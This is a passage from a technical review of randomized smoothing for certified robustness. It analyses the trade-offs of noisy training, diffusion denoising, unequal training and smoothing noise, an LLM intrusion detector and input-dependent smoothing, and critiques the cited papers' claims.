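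Plain noisy training has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest ACR at all three noise levels. Its clean accuracy is 3 to 5 points higher than in 2019, perhaps because Sun and colleagues used four noisy copies per image. Δ, measured against the same clean baseline of 88% to 91%, is now about 7 to 10 points at a noise level of 0.25, 19 to 22 at 0.50 and 37 to 40 at 1.00.

The methods that raise ACR do so by pushing vote shares towards both extremes, so more images have a correct share near 1 than with plain noisy training, but more also have a share near 0. Sun and colleagues used gradient size to measure how strongly easy images (those with a correct share above one half) and hard ones influence training. With plain noisy training at a noise level of 0.5, easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones, compared with 4.28 times with CAT-RS.

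The paper's own method explicitly neglects hard images. After an initial period of plain noisy training, it removes the images that the network still misclassifies under most noise. It then shows the network images with large certified radii more often, and searches for noise vectors of the usual length that cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest ACR of the methods compared, but its clean accuracy was 5 to 10 points below that of plain noisy training.

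Testing the three steps separately gives a more complicated picture. At a noise level of 0.25, removing hard images barely changed clean accuracy (81.2% instead of 81.3%), and showing easy images more often did not change it at all. The search for harmful noise lowered it to 76.7%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. At a noise level of 1, each step had a cost:

- Removing hard images lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.
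- Showing easy images more often lowered it to 49.9%.
- Searching for harmful noise lowered it to 47.3%.

Ignoring hard images therefore barely lowers accuracy at low noise, probably because the network would get most of them wrong anyway. At higher noise, it lowers accuracy on images that the network could have learned to classify.

CAT-RS has lower clean accuracy than plain noisy training on CIFAR-10, but at a noise level of 0.5 it certifies 38.5% of images at radius 1, compared with 23.7% for plain noisy training. The loss of clean accuracy is smaller on ImageNet. At a noise level of 1, both methods have a clean accuracy of 43.6%, but CAT-RS raises the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.875 to 1.071.

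### Removing the noise before classification

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and denoises each image before classifying it. According to Sun and colleagues, Salman and colleagues showed in 2020 that an ordinary pretrained classifier can give strong certificates this way. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini and colleagues denoised the images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise.

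Let C be the ordinary classifier and D the denoiser. The base classifier in the vote is then

f(x + ε) = C( D(x + ε) ).

The certificate covers this combination without a new proof. The only adjustment concerns scale. A diffusion model learns from mixtures √a·x + √(1 − a)·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and a lies between 0 and 1. Smoothing produces x + βz instead. Multiplying this by √a gives a mixture of the right form if

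a = 1/(1 + β²),

with β measured on the pixel scale of the diffusion model. For β = 0.5, a is 0.8, so one multiplies the noisy image by 0.894 and tells the model to remove the amount of noise that corresponds to a = 0.8.

Here the denoiser D is trained on many noise levels, while the classifier C is trained only on clean images, as with α = 0. The user can therefore use one denoiser for every β instead of training a new classifier for each.

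Denoising does not remove the cost in clean accuracy, because D cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed. A perfect learner trained at α = β has the lowest error on noisy images of any classifier. The combination of D and C is also a classifier of noisy images, so its error on them cannot be lower. If denoising beats ordinary noisy training on this measure, D and C must be better networks or have been trained on more data.

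Denoising can also add errors, because denoised images differ from the clean images that C was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) calls this mismatch "covariate shift". It arises partly because a denoiser trained to minimise squared error returns the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and that average may not look like any of them.

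An example on a line shows how much damage this can do. Let 45% of inputs be at −1, 45% at 1 and 10% at 0. Inputs at 0 have label 1 and all others have label 0. The ordinary classifier C outputs 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, so it makes no clean errors. With Gaussian noise at β = 2, a noisy input at z could easily have come from any of the three points, and the ideal denoiser returns

D(z) = 0.794·sinh(z/4) / ( 0.1 + 0.794·cosh(z/4) ).

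This lies between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever |z| is below about 2.49. Inputs at 1 and −1 each land in that range 73% of the time, so the vote gives both label 1, and the clean error is 90%. A perfect learner trained on noisy inputs would output 0 everywhere, because label 0 is more likely at every z, and its clean error would be 10%.

The error arises because the denoiser returns the best estimate in terms of squared error, which can be an average of −1 and 1, and C classifies that average as if it were a real input at 0. Retraining C on the denoiser's output would reduce the clean error to 10%, because C would learn that values near 0 usually come from inputs with label 0. At β = 0.2, the smoothed classifier makes no errors even without retraining, because the noise rarely leaves any doubt about the original input.

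### An improvement in trajectory prediction

Smoothing can also reduce error on unaltered inputs. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for models that predict a vehicle's future path from its recent path. The task is regression, so the smoothed model averages its predictions over noisy copies of the input instead of taking a vote, as it would in classification. Error is the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths.

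The experiments tested two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on two datasets. L-GAP contains left turns in a driving simulator, and rounD contains real traffic at German roundabouts. Each smoothed model averages 20 predictions made with noise added either to the recorded positions or to the control inputs behind them, such as acceleration. On rounD, the experiments also included models trained with noise. The table gives the lowest error among all the smoothed versions of each model.

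| Model and dataset | Error without smoothing | Lowest error with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 m | 0.471 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 m | 1.164 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 m | 0.494 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 m | 0.300 m |

Only ADAPT on rounD improved noticeably, by 8%. The differences on L-GAP are too small to be meaningful, especially since each comes from the best of six settings. For Trajectron++ on rounD, smoothing made the error at least 2.6 times as large, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that smoothing does not compromise accuracy on unaltered inputs.

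The improvement came from a small amount of noise in the control inputs, without noisy training. Training ADAPT with the same noise raised the error from 0.494 to 0.647 metres, higher than the error without smoothing. At the lowest noise level, noisy training reduced the error of Trajectron++ on rounD from 0.341 to 0.300 metres with noise in the positions and from 0.533 to 0.376 metres with noise in the control inputs.

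Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing counteracts overfitting. This is plausible, because averaging removes sharp local variations that a model may have picked up from its training data. The same could happen with a real classifier, and Δ would then be negative. But averaging has an advantage that voting lacks. For a single predicted path, the distance from the average prediction to the truth is never greater than the average distance of the individual predictions:

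‖ E[f(x + ε)] − y ‖ ≤ E‖ f(x + ε) − y ‖.

The corresponding bound for a majority vote has a factor of two because just over half of the answers being wrong makes the label completely wrong, whereas a small error in an average stays small.

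## Training noise that differs from smoothing noise

To find the α with the lowest clean error for a given β, one has to train networks at many values of α, smooth each one at β, and compare their clean errors.

### A grid on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pal and Sulam did this with Gaussian noise, using finely spaced values of α between 0 and 1 and values of β in the same range. For MNIST, they trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and took 100 votes on each of the 10,000 test images. They describe this network as having two outputs, although MNIST has ten digits, so either they used a two-class version or the number is an error. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger deep layer aggregation network, with 200 votes per image on 4,000 test images.

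For each β, they plot error against α and mark the α with the lowest error. On both datasets, this best α is above zero for every β they plot, and it does not always equal β. They conclude that the usual choice of α = β can be improved on.

They label the plotted quantity an estimate of Δ, but their formula gives the smoothed classifier's total error, without subtracting the error of a network trained and used without noise. Subtracting it would lower every curve by the same amount, so the best α is unaffected, but the height of a curve does not measure the accuracy lost to smoothing.

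It is hard to doubt that the best α is above zero, because smoothing a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise usually destroys its accuracy. The exact α with the lowest error is much less certain. If two networks with neighbouring α differ in correctness on 10% of the 4,000 images, sampling alone gives the difference in their errors a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Near the bottom of a flat curve, the true differences may well be smaller than that. If so, the lowest of many finely spaced points would rarely fall exactly at α = β, even if that were the best choice. Pal and Sulam call the MNIST curves stable across random initialisations because the test set has 10,000 images, but a large test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. A stronger test would pick α on one set of images and compare it with α = β on another, over several training runs.

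### Other comparisons of unequal noise

Pal and Sulam write that earlier work had observed the advantage of using different noise levels for training and smoothing, but two of the papers they cite are poor support for this. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same noise level for training and certification unless otherwise specified. *MACER* (2020) compares training methods at each noise level in its main results, which does not test unequal noise either.

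The clearest earlier sweep, in an appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, favours α = β. Cohen and colleagues held β at 0.5 and varied α, and certified accuracy was lower whenever α differed from 0.5. Too little training noise seemed to reduce it more than too much. This is compatible with Pal and Sulam's result, because the α that is best for certified accuracy need not be best for clean error.

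*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) varied the shape of the noise distribution and kept its level at 0.5. For every shape tested, clean accuracy was highest when the vote used the same noise as training. With matched noise, the shape made no difference for a fully connected network but did for two kinds of convolutional network.

In high dimensions, noise vectors can be told apart by length even when their noise levels differ only slightly. For CIFAR-10, the lengths at a given level vary by only about 1.3%, so if α and β differ by 10%, length alone distinguishes training noise from smoothing noise with fewer than one mistake in 10,000. Unless α is very close to β, the network is therefore trained on almost no noise like that used in the vote. When its vote is still accurate, the network has generalised from one noise level to another, which the formula for a perfect learner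 does not describe.

### Do the curves show that regions are close together?

Pal and Sulam infer that photographs have a small interference distance because the curves for photographs resemble those for closely spaced discs. They did not measure the distance, and they say it remains unclear how to determine it efficiently for real data. They also acknowledge that their theory does not imply the benefit of noisy training on photographs. Theorem 4.3 shows that close spacing can make noisy training helpful, but it does not rule out other causes.

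The resemblance is also incomplete, because noisy training helps on photographs at every β plotted, whereas in the disc experiment it starts to help only as β increases. Close spacing could still explain the photograph results if the gaps are small compared with even the lowest β plotted.

The best α can also be above zero and differ from β for other reasons. One is unequal density, which put the best α well below β in the example of the isolated dense interval. Another is how a network labels points off the data, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is why image networks need noisy training.

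The third cause is imperfect learning. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2 centred on the origin, with label +1 to the right of the vertical axis and −1 to the left. A learner sees only two examples, (1, 0.3) with label +1 and (−0.5, 0.2) with label −1. It fits a linear score w·x by least squares and predicts the sign of the score. With unlimited noisy copies of the two examples, the expected loss is

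E Σ( y_i − w·(x_i + V_i) )² = Σ( y_i − w·x_i )² + 2α²‖w‖².

Noise thus adds a penalty on large weights. Solving for w gives a boundary through the origin that is tilted from the vertical by an angle θ, where

tan θ = |0.2α² − 0.175| / (3α² + 0.175).

The clean error is θ/180°. It falls from 25% at α = 0 to 4.3% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α ≈ 0.94, then rises to 1.6% at α = 2. Voting does not move a flat boundary, so the curve is the same for every β. Only one region has label +1, so there is no interference distance, and a perfect learner would make no errors at any α. The benefit comes entirely from the penalty, which counteracts overfitting to two examples.

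Real networks show signs of the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on test images can exceed accuracy on training images when the noise is high, so noisy training limits overfitting. Salman and colleagues first trained their CIFAR-10 networks on small ImageNet images, which raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images had the same effect. The test images were the same throughout, so a good part of the error had come from imperfect learning.

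### How to separate the explanations

Whether noise fills a gap between regions depends on the gap's shape as well as the distance across it. With uniform data, noise fills a flat gap between two large regions only if the gap is thinner than about 1.35α. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with α = 0.25 can fill a ball-shaped gap with a radius of almost 13.9.

A better test would use artificial images from a generator, which can supply as many as needed. A rule applied to the generator's internal variables can label them. The experimenter could then change one factor at a time and repeat the grid.

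| Possible main cause | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Close spacing | Move regions of the same class apart | Noisy training stops helping |
| Labels off the data | Give each noisy copy the clean-trained network's label for the nearest clean image | α = 0 does about as well as noisy training |
| Unequal density | Equalise the density on both sides of each boundary | Noisy training stops helping |
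| Imperfect learning | Add fresh training images | The benefit shrinks towards zero |

One part of this test can be run on ordinary photographs. At β = 0 there is no vote, so a perfect learner cannot gain anything from noisy training. If some positive α still lowers a network's error in this case, the improvement must come from imperfect learning. Repeating the measurement with larger training sets would show how quickly this part of the benefit disappears.

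### A language-model intrusion detector

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) provides evidence from outside image recognition. It smooths two 8-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read a text description of network traffic and name the type of attack, if any. It adds noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes, which number 14 to 27 depending on the dataset.

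Li trained both models on one clean and two noisy copies of each example, with α = 0.25, and then smoothed them at three levels. The table gives clean accuracy after smoothing.

| Dataset and model | β = 0.25 | β = 0.50 | β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 82% | 81% | 78% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
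| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 36% | 32% | 30% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 42% | 38% | 36% |

Clean accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 was about 84% before noisy training, so Δ on this dataset is roughly 2 to 10 points. Each figure for this dataset comes from only 160 examples and has a standard error of about 3 points.

Using four times as much noise in the vote as in training lowers accuracy by at most 6 points in any row, while raising both noise levels from 0.25 to 1 on CIFAR-10 lowers it by 30 points. The detector has far fewer noisy inputs than a CIFAR-10 model, and Li clips each noisy value to its valid range, which limits the effect of large noise. The results show that these models tolerate unequal noise, but not that it is better than equal noise, because Li did not train any models at 0.5 or 1.

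Accuracy fell much more when training and smoothing added noise to different features. With LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 at β = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 fell from 76% to 4% when the vote also added noise to features that had none in training. A model trained with noise in all features reached 57% in the same kind of vote.

Accuracy in the study also depended heavily on the learner. On RT-IoT2022, Li raised the number of noisy copies per example from two to four while keeping α and β at 0.25. Accuracy rose from 36% to 83% for LLaMA3 and from 42% to 70% for Qwen3. On CIC-IDS-2018, the same change lowered LLaMA3's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

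Li also smoothed two decision-tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM. On HIKARI-2021, with β = 0.25 and no noisy training for any model, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 33% for LLaMA3, 57% for Qwen3, 67% for XGBoost and 80% for LightGBM. All four models used the same data, so the interference distance was the same. How much a classifier needs noisy training therefore depends heavily on how it learns, and one cannot infer the spacing of the regions from its error curve.

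### Training over a range of noise levels

A network trained at one noise level may work poorly when the vote uses another. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, using CIFAR-10, a network of four convolutional layers and 1,000 votes per image. They held α at 0.5 and varied β. No single β gave both the highest certified accuracy and the largest radii, and they expect a network with fixed α to work well when β is close to α. Their sweep helps with choosing β for a network that is already trained, but it does not identify the best α for a required β.

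They also trained one network on many levels, drawing α uniformly between 0 and 1 for each image. It did better than the networks trained at a single level when the noise was relatively large. They estimate that it could replace all the single-level networks trained at 0.37 and above.

This may work because the length of a high-dimensional noise vector nearly determines its noise level, so a learner that can estimate the level from a noisy image can treat each level separately. A perfect learner trained on the whole range would label an image with noise β almost the same way as a learner trained only at α = β. Training over a range is therefore closer to setting α = β for every β at once than to finding a better α that differs from β. Its advantage over single-level training must come from better learning, for instance because easier images help the network with harder ones.

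### Smoothing noise that depends on the input

Letting β vary between inputs, instead of changing α, can lower clean error below what any fixed β achieves. Suppose inputs are uniform on [−5, 25] and have label 1 on [−1, 1] and [9, 19]. The base classifier is right except on [12.9, 15.1], where it outputs 0. With uniform smoothing noise, the vote corrects this mistake only if the half-width is at least 2.2, but it outputs 0 on all of [−1, 1] if the half-width exceeds 2. Any fixed half-width therefore gives an error of at least 2/30, or 6.7%. Using a half-width of 1 for inputs below 5 and 3 for the rest removes all errors.

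The ordinary certificate does not cover such a classifier. Its proof requires the same noise at x and x + δ, but an adversary who moves the input may now change the noise as well. For example, let the base classifier output 1 only on [−1, 1], and let the vote use Gaussian noise with β = 0.5 for inputs less than 0.1 from zero and β = 2 elsewhere. At 0, label 1 gets 95.4% of the vote, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.845. At 0.1, which is well within that radius, label 1 gets only 38% and the prediction changes.

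Keeping changes in β small does not solve the problem in high dimensions. Noise vectors at levels 10% apart almost never have the same length, so a base classifier could give one label to almost all the noisy copies at the first level and another label to almost all those at the second. The vote share at one level therefore gives almost no information about the share at the other. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calls this problem a curse of dimensionality. It tested varying noise on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with β starting near their training level and rising above it. The paper notes that this training noise is not quite right, because α should either follow β for each input or equal the average β. It did not base this recommendation on a sweep over α.

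*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the problem by requiring β to be constant near each input. Let R_β be the radius within which β does not change, and R the ordinary certified radius at that β. The answer is then constant within the smaller of the two radii, because every input in that ball uses the same noise and the ordinary certificate applies. In the example, this radius is 0.1. The guarantee holds because β is locally constant, although the paper attributes the freedom to vary β between inputs to a different style of proof.

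To establish R_β, the method also smooths the choice of β. One of a few noise levels is chosen by vote using a second network, and the certificate for that vote gives a distance the input can move without changing the choice. The noise-level vote and the classification vote are each allotted half of the permitted failure probability, so their combined failure probability stays within the limit. Hase and colleagues use a network that can choose any noise level, and they calculate a range that the choice must stay within. A valid certificate would have to hold for every level in that range, but they check only three, so their reported radii are approximate.

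The results for clean error are mixed. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at radius 0 is clean accuracy. All rows use a denoiser before the classifier. The first four rows use the same classifier, and the last uses a fine-tuned one.

| Smoothing noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
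| 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 68.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Chosen for each image, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Choosing the noise for each image gives much higher clean accuracy than using β = 1 for every image, and still certifies some images at radius 2. But a fixed β = 0.5 does better than even the fine-tuned version at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.25. One reason is that the selector learns which noise level gives the largest certified radius rather than the correct label. Its training also excludes images with no certified radius at any level.

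Fine-tuning trains the classifier with the noise level chosen for each image, so that α equals β for every image. On ImageNet, with levels of 0.5 and 1, this raised clean accuracy from 67.8% to 74.0%. A fixed level of 0.5 without fine-tuning gives 74.4% but certifies no images at radius 2, where the fine-tuned version certifies 17.0%. Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin, tries several levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate. It had higher clean accuracy than the fine-tuned version (75.0%) and certified more images at radius 2 (25.2%), but it was less accurate at radii between 0 and 2.
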